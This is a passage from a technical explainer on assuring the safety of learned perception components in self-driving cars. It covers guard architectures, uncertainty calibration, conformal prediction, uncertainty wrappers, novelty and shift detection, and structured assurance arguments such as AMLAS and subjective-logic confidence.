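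Diverse sensors are another possible remedy, though their benefit depends on how the guard combines them. Suppose two sensors each miss 1 percent of hazards. If the guard brakes when either sensor reports a hazard, it could miss as few as 1 in 10,000, but it will also brake for either sensor's false alarms. If it brakes only when both do, it avoids most false alarms but may miss almost 2 percent of hazards. A guard can also use a simpler model of the scene than the main system does. For example, it might put a safety margin around every object without distinguishing cyclists from posts. That seems easier to get right, but Bloomfield and Rushby say it is hard to provide credible assurance for it.

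They place more hope in layers like those in nuclear power stations, where a control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within safe limits without stopping it, and an assured shutdown system acts only if both fail to keep it safe. In a car, a second learned system concerned only with safety could serve as the limitation system. If the main system classified an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepared to drive over it, the emergency brake alone would detect an unidentified obstacle and stop the car abruptly. The limitation system would also treat the object as an unidentified obstacle, but it could change lanes well before the brake had to act.

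The table compares the main arrangements that Bloomfield and Rushby consider.

| Arrangement | Can engineers assure it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Learned perception and planning, no guard | No | Nothing stops a dangerous action |
| Guard that checks actions against the same learned picture | No | It misses whatever the picture omits |
| Guard with its own learned perception | No | Both systems may misread the same scene |
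| Diverse learned perception systems that build one picture, plus an action guard | Weakly | Nobody can show how much the diversity helps |
| Conventional backup guard | Yes, for the hazards it covers | Late, abrupt or needless interventions |
| Conventional backup with a learned safety layer before it | Yes, for the hazards it covers | The backup still covers only some hazards |

The last arrangement requires much less of machine learning than the usual one. The learned safety layer only has to make emergency braking rare enough for passengers to tolerate, rather than prevent nearly every accident, and a developer can measure the frequency of emergency braking in an ordinary test programme. However, the conventional backup must still deal with every serious hazard that gets past the other layers, and nobody has yet shown that a backup without machine learning can do this in city driving.

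Narrower operating domains make that task easier. Bloomfield and Rushby propose several backup guards, each for a small set of conditions that they call a micro-ODD. In slow traffic, forward radar with emergency braking may be enough. On a motorway, cameras with conventional image processing could look further ahead, and the guard could reduce speed instead of braking hard. A separate detector would recognise the current conditions and select the guard. They think this task is simple enough to assure, possibly without machine learning. That may be true for telling a motorway from a traffic jam, but it is less obvious for telling a wet road from a dry one. In the braking example, confusing the two caused a collision at 32 mph.

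A developer can also change the job so that a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own isolated track instead of a route it shares with cars and pedestrians. The bus would no longer need sophisticated perception, but it could only go where there is a track.

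## The case for estimating its uncertainty in operation

A guard can stop a dangerous output whatever its cause. Another approach is for the system to estimate how likely each output is to be wrong. A vision system that mislabels one image in a hundred may be good enough for a safe car if the car can identify which labels are doubtful. It can then slow down, look again or hand over to a person.

The National Academies describe a car whose vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should respond to this uncertainty by slowing down and moving closer so that its cameras get a better picture, whereas safety engineers have traditionally tried to remove uncertainty. At night it could also turn up its headlights, and if the object looks unfamiliar and able to move, the car should leave a wide margin around it. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that needs 43.3 metres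 to stop has 2.8 seconds to take more images of an object 100 metres away before it must brake.

How doubtful an object has to be before the car slows depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that the object is a person, c the cost of slowing down for nothing and C the cost of hitting someone. Slowing down is the better choice when

p·C > c, which means p > c/C.

If a collision is 100,000 times as bad as a needless delay, the car should keep its speed only when p is below 1 in 100,000. The estimate therefore has to be accurate at very small values, which are the hardest to check. By the zero-failure rule, confirming a claim of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 cases without an error.

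### Calibration

A component's probabilities are calibrated if they match the frequencies that occur in use. Of all the objects to which it gives a 90 percent chance of being a cyclist, 90 percent should be cyclists. The same applies when a component predicts a set of places where a pedestrian may go next. If it gives the set a probability of 99 percent, the pedestrian should go to one of those places in 99 percent of such cases.

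Most classifiers already produce a number between 0 and 1 for each label. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, warn that these numbers are mostly not real probabilities and tend to be overconfident, because they come from the training data. A classifier computes a raw score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities proportional to their exponentials. With raw scores of 4 for "cyclist" and 0 for "post", the cyclist gets e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or 98 percent. A common correction, temperature scaling, first divides every raw score by the same number T. With T = 2, the cyclist gets 88 percent, and the ranking of the labels stays the same.

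Engineers choose the T that best fits a separate set of labelled cases. The National Academies note that this takes very little data because there is little to adjust, and that a system can readjust T during operation if it soon learns the correct answers. A car can observe within seconds where a pedestrian went, but it may never find out whether a shape it passed in the fog was a post.

Calibration alone does not make an estimate useful. A classifier that is right 95 percent of the time and attaches "95 percent" to every image is perfectly calibrated, but the car cannot use its estimates to decide when to slow down. Researchers therefore often use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the label was right, 0 if it was wrong), so lower is better. This classifier scores 0.0475. If it instead gave 99 percent to nine tenths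 of the images and 59 percent to the rest, and both figures were accurate, it would score 0.033.

### Ensembles and Bayesian networks

An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train on the same task from different random starting weights. The members usually agree where the data determine the answer, but chance has more influence on what each one learned where the data are thin, so disagreement is a sign of epistemic uncertainty. *probly* (2026) describes a "credal wrapper", which takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each label. If five networks give "pedestrian" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.20, the average is 0.70 and the range is 0.20 to 0.95. For a blurred picture of a familiar kind, all five might give about 0.70. The average is the same, but more training data would be likely to help only in the first case.

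However, the members share their training data, so they can make the same mistake, just as separately developed guards can fail in the same hard situations.

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. Training narrows this distribution, and the remaining spread produces a spread of outputs. Exact calculation is infeasible for large networks, so engineers use approximations, which can reduce accuracy. In *Epistemic Wrapping for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the ordinary Bayesian network correctly labelled only 72 percent of a standard set of handwritten digits, while simple conventional networks exceed 95 percent on the same task. A modified version reached 91 percent, though the ordinary network may just have been a poor baseline.

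*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) objects that ensembles and Bayesian networks need a lot of computation and generally lack statistical guarantees. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) makes the same objection to learned uncertainty estimates in general. Engineers who train one model to estimate another's errors still need a reason to trust the model that makes the estimates.

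### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives the system a set of labels instead of a single label, and guarantees that the set contains the correct label at a frequency chosen in advance. The method works with any classifier and takes four steps.

1. Choose a score that measures how badly a label fits an input. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to the label.
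2. Run the classifier on n labelled cases that played no part in its training, and record the score of the correct label in each case. These are the calibration cases.
3. Choose the allowed error α and sort the scores. Let q be the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new input, output every label whose score is at most q.

With 99 calibration cases and an allowed error of 5 percent, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so q is the 95th smallest score. Suppose q is 0.8. The set then contains every label with a probability of at least 0.2. If the classifier gives a distant shape probabilities of 0.55 for "cyclist", 0.30 for "pedestrian", 0.10 for "post" and 0.05 for "animal", the set contains "cyclist" and "pedestrian", and the planner has to leave room for both. If it gives a sharp picture 0.97 for "cyclist", the set contains only that label.

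The proof is short. Put the score of the new case's correct label together with the 99 calibration scores. If all 100 cases arose in the same way, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is at most q when its rank is 95 or lower, and the chance of that is 95 percent (ties can only raise it). In general,

P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α.

This argument does not require the classifier to be accurate or its probabilities to be calibrated. A bad classifier just produces large sets. A set of every possible label always contains the correct one but helps the planner very little.

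The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that any ordering of the 100 cases would have been equally likely. Independent random draws from the same conditions are exchangeable. Calibration pictures from July and a new picture from December generally are not, and neither are successive frames of a video.

Even when exchangeability holds, the 95 percent is an average over all inputs. Coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the correct label, could be 98 percent on dry roads and 68 percent in rain. If it rains one tenth of the time, overall coverage is still 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68%, or 95 percent. The guarantee also averages over the random choice of calibration cases. About one in 40 random calibration sets of 99 cases would give a threshold with true coverage below 90 percent.

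Stricter error targets require more calibration data. If the number of calibration cases, n, is less than 1/α − 1, where α is the allowed error, no available score is high enough to satisfy the rule in step 3, so the prediction set has to include every label. An allowed error of 5 percent therefore requires at least 19 calibration cases, and an allowed error of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999.

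### Uncertainty wrappers

Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute for software engineering, has developed the uncertainty wrapper, a method that gives different uncertainty estimates for different conditions. The wrapper is a separate component that treats the machine-learning model as a black box and returns an upper bound on the probability that the model's output is wrong. It follows Kläs's division of uncertainty into three layers: model fit, data quality and scope compliance.

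Engineers begin by listing quality factors that could affect the output, such as rain, darkness, motion blur or dirt on the lens. An algorithm then builds a decision tree, a series of questions such as "Is it raining?" and "Is the sign more than 15 metres away?", that sorts situations into groups with similar error rates. The engineers run the component on fresh, representative data, count its errors in each group, and calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be. By the zero-failure rule, a group with no errors in 600 cases has an upper bound of 0.5 percent at 95 percent confidence, compared with about 3.2 percent for a group with twelve errors in 600 cases. A group with no errors in only 50 cases has a bound of 5.8 percent, so the wrapper reports higher uncertainty where there is little data.

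In operation, the sensors determine which group the current situation belongs to, and the wrapper looks up the bound. It also estimates the chance that the component is outside its intended scope, for instance by comparing the car's position with a map. A simple and cautious way to combine the two is to assume that every output outside the scope is wrong:

P(wrong) ≤ P(outside the scope) + bound for the group.

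A 1 percent chance of being outside the scope and a bound of 0.5 percent give 1.5 percent.

Engineers and domain experts can read the tree and challenge it, which they cannot do with the weights of an ensemble. But its uncertainty estimates change abruptly at the boundaries between groups, so a pedestrian at 14.9 metres may get a much lower uncertainty than one at 15.1 metres. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives on simulated pedestrian detection. All five made these changes less abrupt, but were harder to interpret and took longer to run.

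In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested uncertainty wrappers on series of pictures taken from a car as it approaches a German traffic sign. They added rain, haze, dirt and six other defects to the pictures, in combinations based on weather records and street maps. The network mislabelled 7.89 percent of the pictures. Taking a majority vote over its labels so far in each series reduced this to 5.57 percent on average, and to 3.69 percent by the tenth picture.

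The vote made the uncertainty harder to estimate because successive errors are not independent. A dirty lens, for example, can cause several errors in a row. Groß and colleagues found that multiplying the individual uncertainties led to overconfidence at almost every level. They got better results by giving the tree information about the whole series, including the share of earlier labels that matched the current vote and the number of different labels so far. For about two thirds of the cases, the improved wrapper bounded the uncertainty at 0.72 percent with 99.9 percent confidence.

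A wrapper of this kind might have helped in Tempe, where the label alternated between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" for several seconds. These changes should have produced a high uncertainty estimate, giving the system a reason to slow down before it predicted the path correctly.

Jöckel and colleagues applied wrappers to networks that identify cell types in blood samples, and combined the uncertainty bounds for individual cells into a range for the cell count of the whole sample. Suppose a network labels 3,000 of 10,000 cells as lymphocytes, with an uncertainty of 1 percent for each, and labels the other 7,000 as other types, with an uncertainty of 0.5 percent for each. The estimated lymphocyte count then ranges from 2,970 to 3,035. A doctor can judge whether that range is narrow enough for a diagnosis.

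The bounds in both studies depend on how representative the calibration data are. The traffic-sign wrapper used nearly 110,000 calibration pictures, but they came from 392 original series, each of which the researchers altered in 28 ways. Pictures of the same sign are not independent tests, so a calculation that treats them as independent will give bounds that are too low. The confidence level accounts only for chance variation in the calibration data and does not correct for this.

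More importantly, neither study built a scope model, because all the data came from inside the intended scope. The blood samples came from 100 healthy donors, whereas doctors use such cell counts to look for immune disorders. The results are good evidence that wrappers can rank familiar situations by difficulty, but not evidence about how they handle unfamiliar ones.

### Learning the error rate of each situation in use

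A wrapper's bounds normally stay fixed after release. CUBICS, the method for learning from field data that Herd and colleagues published in August 2026, keeps updating its estimates. It keeps a count of successes r and failures s for each situation, such as "rainy night", and calculates

estimated success rate = (r + 2a)/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2),

where a is the success rate that engineers assume before they have any data, usually 0.5. With no data the uncertainty is 1, and it shrinks towards 0 as cases accumulate.

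Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 cycles of a component with known failure rates in eight situations. The estimates moved towards the true rates and stayed most uncertain in the rarest situations. The researchers then trained YOLOv12, a widely used type of object detector, on a large collection of driving images and counted how many of the people in the validation images it detected.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
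|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled figure would badly mislead a planner in fog, despite its apparent precision. With the separate figures, a developer can restrict the car's use in fog or collect more foggy images. Herd and colleagues also combined the situations into one overall estimate, and the success rate was again 65.3 percent. Its uncertainty was about 21 times the pooled value because it included uncertainty about the rare situations and about how often each situation occurs.

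The foggy estimate is still weak. The 22 people may have appeared in just a few pictures, and the count gives the same weight to a distant, half-hidden person as to someone directly in front of the car. The estimate also depends on recognising fog correctly. Herd and colleagues tested this by moving some of the clear-day results into the foggy category, and the foggy estimate rose visibly even when they moved only a few. The foggy category is so small that one percent of the clear-day cases, about 42 people, is almost twice its size. By the formula, a fog detector that misclassified that one percent as foggy could raise the category's success rate from 25 to about 51 percent, hiding much of the system's poor performance in fog.

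Herd and colleagues also acknowledge that old observations count as much as new ones, so the estimates may be overconfident after the component's performance changes.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some systems therefore have a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is unlike anything in the training data. A typical one compares internal representations. As a network processes an image x, its later layers produce a list of numbers h(x) that summarises the features it has learned to use. The detector calculates the distance from h(x) to the nearest training example,

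d(x) = min ‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖ over all training examples xᵢ,

and raises an alarm if d(x) exceeds a threshold.

The weakness is in h, because deep networks are what the National Academies call "lazy": they learn to represent only what their training task requires. A network that has to tell cars from trucks may need little more than size and shape. If a horse-drawn carriage has the outline of a car, h may give it almost the same numbers as a car, and d will be close to zero. No threshold can then separate the two, because h has not kept the information that distinguishes them. Developers make such gaps rarer by training on data that are as varied as possible, but they cannot rule them out.

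Some such limit applies to every detector, because its design and training data alone determine which inputs it accepts. If a new kind of object later appears and all its images fall among the accepted inputs, the detector will miss every one of them. It could avoid this only by rejecting everything it was not trained on, including new pictures of ordinary cars. A guarantee therefore needs an assumption about what the unfamiliar inputs will be like. In 2022, Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that in some settings, notably when unfamiliar inputs overlap with familiar ones, no algorithm can learn to detect the unfamiliar ones reliably. They also identified conditions under which learning is possible.

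Engineers can hold back some kinds of object from training, measure how many of them the detector catches, and extrapolate from how that number improves as they train on more kinds. But this still assumes the held-back objects are typical of the new kinds the detector will encounter.

### Comparing whole batches

Unusual conditions are easier to recognise from many images than from one. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* (2024) explains SafeML, which compares the statistical distribution of recent inputs with that of the training data. One of its measures, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 20 percent of the training images but 70 percent of the recent ones fall below a certain brightness, the distance is at least 0.5. When the distance crosses a threshold, the system can disregard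 the component's output or switch to a safer mode.

A follow-up, Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024), estimates a network's error rate on a batch of images from the batch's distance from the training data. The researchers artificially degraded images with effects such as blur and fog, grouped them into 1,500 batches of 50, and fitted a curve relating distance to error rate. They then applied the curve to ten familiar and ten unfamiliar batches for each of two tasks.

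| Task | Source of the images | Estimated error rate per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising traffic signs | Same collection of traffic signs | 0 to 11% |
| Recognising traffic signs | House numbers | 88 to 100% |
| Detecting people | Same collection of everyday photographs | 1 to 15% |
| Detecting people | City street scenes | 43 to 47% |

The separation is clear in both tasks. The estimates for house numbers are also about right, because any traffic sign the network reports there is an error. Fraunhofer IESE did not report how often the detector failed on the street scenes, so the estimates of 43 to 47 percent may be far from the actual failure rate. Street scenes differ statistically from holiday snapshots, but people look much the same in both.

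Collecting a batch also takes time. At ten images a second, 50 images take five seconds, and a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers the whole 100 metres to the unidentified object in that time. One strange object in an otherwise normal street also hardly changes the statistics of a batch.

False alarms also limit the monitor's sensitivity. Even if nothing has changed, 50 independent images will differ from the training data by a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.19 or more about 5 percent of the time. At 720 batches an hour, an alarm threshold of 0.19 would cause about 36 false alarms an hour. Raising the threshold to 0.38 would reduce false alarms to fewer than one in 1,000 hours, but the monitor would then miss milder changes. Real video frames resemble each other, so batches vary more by chance and false alarms are more frequent than calculated here.

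### When conditions change

A car's uncertainty estimate matters most in conditions that differ from those of the calibration data, which the guarantees above do not cover. In the rain example, conformal prediction achieved the guaranteed 95 percent coverage because it rained one tenth of the time. If the car moves to a place where it rains half the time, coverage falls to 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 68%, or 83 percent. The sets would then miss the correct label more than three times as often as the guarantee allows, although neither the classifier nor the threshold has changed.

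In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues measured the general effect by distorting test images more and more strongly and checking the probabilities that various methods produced. The estimates from every method got worse as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary test images but poorly under strong distortion, and good calibration on ordinary images was not a reliable sign of good calibration on distorted ones. Ensembles generally held up best.

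Engineers can adapt conformal prediction to changing conditions by calibrating each condition separately, with one threshold for dry roads and another for rain. The guarantee then doesn't depend on how often it rains. However, each condition needs at least 19 calibration cases for an allowed error of 5 percent and 9,999 for an error of 1 in 10,000, and the system has to recognise the condition correctly. Another approach keeps a single threshold but gives more weight to calibration cases that have become more common. If rain is now five times as frequent, each rainy case counts five times as much as before. Engineers have to know how the frequencies have changed, and weighting cannot make up for a condition that is missing from the calibration data.

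A third approach needs no knowledge of the change. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021 that the system should adjust its threshold after every case. Let α be the allowed error, αₜ the setting in use at step t, and errₜ equal 1 if the set missed the correct label and 0 otherwise. Then

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where γ is a small step size. A miss lowers the setting, which makes later sets larger, and a success raises it slightly. Over a long run the share of misses approaches α however the conditions change, because an excess of misses keeps enlarging the sets until they include every label.

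The guarantee covers the long-run average, so it allows a burst of errors just after a change. With α = 5 percent and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the setting by 0.95 percentage points. If a car drives into fog where only a setting below 0.5 percent would give adequate sets, its sets must miss the correct label at least five times before the setting gets that low. A larger γ would shorten the burst but make the sets fluctuate more in ordinary driving.

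The system also has to find out each time whether the set contained the correct label. It can do this when predicting where a pedestrian will walk, because the car observes the actual path a few seconds later. If the car never detects a pedestrian, however, the system receives no information that it made an error.

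## The case for a structured safety argument

Each approach so far depends on an assumption that cannot be verified within that approach, for example that the tests match real use or that a guard's sensors will detect the hazard.

Supporters of assurance cases conclude that no single technique is enough, and that engineers should combine their evidence in a written argument that others can inspect. To write the argument, engineers must state what each piece of evidence is meant to show and what assumptions it depends on. This makes gaps easier to notice before the system goes into use, although it produces no new evidence about the learned component.

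### A small argument for a pedestrian detector

An assurance case consists of claims, evidence and argument steps. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes claims as statements about the system, its development or its environment, and evidence as the observations, measurements or experiments that justify some of those claims. An argument step derives a parent claim from subclaims and includes a written explanation of why the parent claim follows.

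Suppose a university wants to run a driverless shuttle bus on its campus in daylight. The top claim is that the pedestrian detector is good enough for this job, and four subclaims support it.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| Missing one pedestrian encounter in 1,000 is acceptable | Hazard analysis of the bus, including its emergency brake | The brake may fail in the same situations |
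| The test encounters represent the route | A log of who crosses, when and in what weather | The log covers only term time |
| The detector misses at most one such encounter in 1,000 | 3,000 test encounters without a miss | The people who checked the recordings may have missed someone too |
| The bus runs the version that engineers tested | Version records and a test on the bus's own computer | Engineers may have compressed the network to fit that computer |

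The engineers measured zero misses in 3,000 encounters, but they need a claim about future encounters. The result supports an upper bound of one miss in 1,000 encounters with 95 percent confidence under the zero-failure rule, provided the test encounters are a random sample of those on the route. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend separating a claim about "something measured" from one about "something useful", and stating the conditions that connect them as a side-claim, which here is that the tests represent the route.

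If a reviewer finds that the log covers only term time, everyone can work out which conclusions are affected. The test results are still correct, but they no longer support a claim about August, when the campus may be full of visiting children. The university can collect summer data, stop the bus in summer, or record the doubt and explain why it is acceptable. The problem would have been harder to find in a test report that gave only the 3,000 successes.

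Developers write the case and want it accepted, so it may still be one-sided. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore have separate assessors review it and allow them to commission their own analyses.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

Engineers can use an existing structure instead of inventing one for each new component. In 2021 Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published the *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS). It divides the assurance work into six stages, each with a standard argument pattern that engineers fill in for their own component. For the shuttle bus, the stages would work as follows.

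1. Scoping. Engineers start from the hazards of the whole bus and decide which safety requirements the detector has to meet. They must describe the bus, the route and the detector's role well enough to justify that allocation. If the bus has to stop before it reaches a person, the detector has to report the person early enough for the brakes to work.
2. Requirements. They translate this into measurable requirements on performance, such as the share of people detected and the error in their position, and on robustness, such as how well the detector copes with rain or unusual postures. They must show that a detector that met these requirements would do its part in keeping the bus safe.
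3. Data. They specify what the data must contain and show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough. They also keep separate sets for training, for the developers' own tests and for the final verification.
4. Learning. They justify the type of network and the way they trained it, and show that it meets the requirements on the developers' test data.
5. Verification. They check the finished network against the requirements, using data that played no part in its development. Testing and formal proofs can both contribute.
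6. Deployment. They show that the detector still meets its requirements once it is installed in the bus, and that the bus can tolerate its remaining errors. They also have to plan for the assumptions about the route ceasing to hold.

Engineers are meant to repeat the stages. If verification shows that the detector misses people pushing bicycles, they may have to change the data, the requirements or even the detector's task. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* notes that AMLAS also requires engineers to consider the component within the wider system and its operating context.

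AMLAS is most useful for guarding against omissions. It doesn't determine how much evidence is enough, and a mistake in an early stage can carry through all the later ones. If nobody thought of wheelchair users when writing the requirements, the data may contain none, and the detector can still pass every later check.

### How uncertainty enters the argument

Burton and Herd, who wrote the 2023 paper that comments on AMLAS, tried to identify where such mistakes come from. They start with the safety claim as a contract. Let M be the learned component, A(i) the assumptions that an input i must satisfy, and G(i, M(i)) the guarantee that the output must satisfy. Since some errors will always remain, the component is acceptably safe if

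P(G(i, M(i)) holds, given that A(i) holds) ≥ the required level.

The probability depends on how often each input occurs in use, which nobody knows exactly for a busy street, so engineers estimate the probability from a sample. They usually also measure substitutes for the guarantee, such as robustness to sensor noise, and assume that good scores mean the guarantee holds. Burton and Herd call the difference between the estimated and actual failure rates the assurance gap.

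They trace the gap to three sources. The setting and the task may be too complex for anyone to describe every relevant situation. The learned component may be too complex for anyone to predict how it generalises. The observations used as evidence may be incomplete or wrong, for instance because the data came from another city or because annotators drew the bounding boxes badly.

Statistics can deal with only part of this. Burton and Herd use four levels of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow. For the shuttle bus, the first is chance, since even a good detector will sometimes miss someone. The second is the statistical uncertainty left after 3,000 tests. The third is whether the tests are complete and relevant evidence for the claim. The fourth is whether the engineers understand the situation well enough to judge that relevance. Another 30,000 tests from the same term-time log would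 greatly reduce the statistical uncertainty, but they wouldn't show how well the detector works in August.

They apply this analysis to a neural network that recognises pedestrians and relies partly on a novelty detector. An argument that the novelty detector makes the system safer needs three things:

- a definition of an unfamiliar input, which is difficult when nobody can fully define a familiar one
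- evidence that the detector catches unfamiliar inputs, although these are rare and engineers may have to create them artificially
- evidence that unfamiliar inputs cause a significant share of the dangerous errors, although engineers often cannot tell why a network made an error

A high score on a novelty benchmark addresses only the second of these. Burton and Herd suggest avoiding the question of how to define a pedestrian by requiring the system to detect every obstacle, human or not.

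Burton and Herd conclude that whether a convincing safety argument is possible depends on which kinds of uncertainty occur together. It may be possible if the setting is complex but engineers understand the component well, or if the component is opaque but its task is simple and well defined. They point to an earlier safety argument for a simple learned function, whose developers could determine the relevant properties of both the environment and the model. They considered a convincing argument inconceivable with the methods of 2023 if the setting, the task and the component are all highly uncertain.

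A car with learned perception in city traffic seems to belong in that last group. Burton and Herd recommend restricting where such a system operates and loosening the restrictions as evidence from operation accumulates. This is sensible engineering, but it is also a staged release, so Koopman's objection about exposing the public to risk applies unless the first restrictions are tight enough to justify the initial release on their own.

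### Expressing confidence as a number

Someone has to decide whether the remaining doubts are small enough. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives a historical example for each side of the dispute over whether to express those doubts as a number. Decision makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion, which contributed to its failure. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical estimates of risk while engineers were seriously worried about how the rubber seals would behave in the cold.

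A single probability can hide how much evidence lies behind it. Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed, therefore uses three numbers that add up to 1: belief that a claim is true, disbelief, and uncertainty. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, give the standard rule for r observations that support a claim and s that oppose it:

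belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

With 98 supporting observations and none against, belief is 98/100 = 0.98, disbelief is 0 and uncertainty is 2/100 = 0.02. CUBICS calculates its success rates by adding half of the uncertainty to the belief, which here gives a single probability of 0.99.

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty are most useful when a single probability would be ambiguous. With no observations, belief and disbelief are 0 and uncertainty is 1. With 49 observations on each side, belief and disbelief are both 0.49 and uncertainty is 0.02. The probability is 0.5 in both cases, but in the first the engineers know nothing about the detector, and in the second they have good evidence that it fails about half the time.

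After 98 successes, 0.99 is a reasonable probability that the detector will find the next pedestrian. But it would be a serious mistake to be 98 percent confident that the detector misses fewer than one in 1,000 pedestrians, because a detector that misses one in 100 would pass 98 independent tests about 37 percent of the time.

### How doubt passes up the argument

Suppose reviewers are 95 percent confident in each of the four subclaims about the shuttle bus. The top claim needs all of them, and in the worst case their doubts never overlap. The cautious rule is therefore to add the doubts:

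doubt in the parent claim ≤ sum of the doubts in its subclaims.

If an argument has four subclaims, each with 5 percent doubt, the doubts add up to 20 percent, so confidence in the top claim is at least 80 percent. With 20 such subclaims, the doubts would add up to 100 percent and the guaranteed minimum would be zero. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend this calculation and a similar one that multiplies the confidence in each subclaim, but they now reserve both for special cases. Large arguments always score badly under these rules, whatever their structure.

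Their new method takes into account why a claim has several subclaims. If two independent lines of evidence support the same claim, the method multiplies the doubts. In their example, engineers are 95 percent confident from testing that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90 percent confident from an automated analysis of the code. The combined doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, which gives 99.5 percent confidence. If the subclaims instead cover different hazards or conditions, the method averages the confidences, weighting each by how much of the total concern its subclaim covers.

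Multiplying doubts raises the same problem as multiplying the failure rates of two guards, because the lines of evidence may share a weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore multiply the combined confidence by the confidence in a side-claim that the two lines are independent. If the confidence in independence is 90 percent, the combined figure falls from 99.5 percent to about 89.6 percent. This is lower than the 95 percent from testing alone, so adding a second line of evidence has reduced the calculated confidence. By their own reasoning, two lines of evidence that overlap completely would still support the 95 percent. Using that figure for the 10 percent chance that independence fails gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99 percent. The two methods treat the same doubt but differ by almost ten percentage points, which is a good reason not to take such figures too literally.

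Even a rough figure can reveal where the risk lies. Let P be the confidence that the argument is correct. The overall risk is then

P × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is not).

A system might fail once in a million hours if its safety argument is correct and once in 1,000 hours if the argument is wrong. If reviewers are 99 percent confident in the argument, the overall failure rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, eleven times the claimed rate. Nearly all of that comes from the 1 percent chance that the argument is wrong, so reducing the detector's claimed failure rate tenfold would hardly lower the risk, while halving the chance that the argument is wrong would almost halve it.

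### Updating confidence during operation

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that once engineers have validated a system, a conventional safety case changes little until the next design change or certification. For a learned component, conditions may change while the design stays the same. Herd and Heinemann therefore attach a measurement to a claim and update confidence in the claim while the system runs.

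They demonstrated this on a neural network that detects traffic cones at simulated highway construction sites. In tests before operation, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The rule gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. The researchers then increased the uncertainty because the test data might be poor. During operation, a monitor counts a video frame as a violation if the network misses at least half of the nearby cones. After every ten frames, it calculates a new opinion. If three of the ten are violations, belief is 7/12 = 0.58, disbelief is 3/12 = 0.25 and uncertainty is 2/12 = 0.17.

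Adding these counts to the test results would lower belief only from 95.6 to 95.5 percent, because ten frames are few compared with 2,440 cones. Herd and Heinemann wanted a violation to have an immediate effect, so after combining the old and new evidence, they move part of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief from the latest frames. Frames without violations raise confidence only gradually.

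In the simulations, confidence fell quickly when the network missed cones and then recovered slowly. In a short night-time scenario, the monitor collected little data, so considerable uncertainty remained. These results show that the method behaved as its designers intended, but not that its figures are accurate. Because of the deliberate penalty, the belief is no longer an ordinary statistical estimate, and it is probably better to treat it as an alarm level than as the probability that the claim is true.

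The monitor also relied on the simulator for the position of every cone, which let it count the ones the network missed. On a real road, it would need another source for this information, and a second perception system might miss the same cones. Herd and Heinemann assume that successive groups of ten frames are independent, though they plan to relax this assumption, and they acknowledge that the thresholds will need a lot of tuning. With the threshold they chose, a frame counts as a success even when the network misses four out of ten cones.

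### Do the numbers mean anything?

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016; journal version 2017) examined twelve methods for calculating confidence in an assurance argument. Graydon and Holloway, of NASA's Langley Research Center, knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results when used by working safety engineers. Proponents usually presented an example with a plausible answer instead of running a controlled experiment or checking the method against past cases.

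Graydon and Holloway then altered the published examples to see whether the answers remained plausible. As Bloomfield and Rushby recount, many did not:

- In an argument with 20 subclaims, one can be almost certainly false without much effect on the result. If reviewers are 99 percent confident in 19 of them and 5 percent confident in the last, the plain average is still 94 percent.
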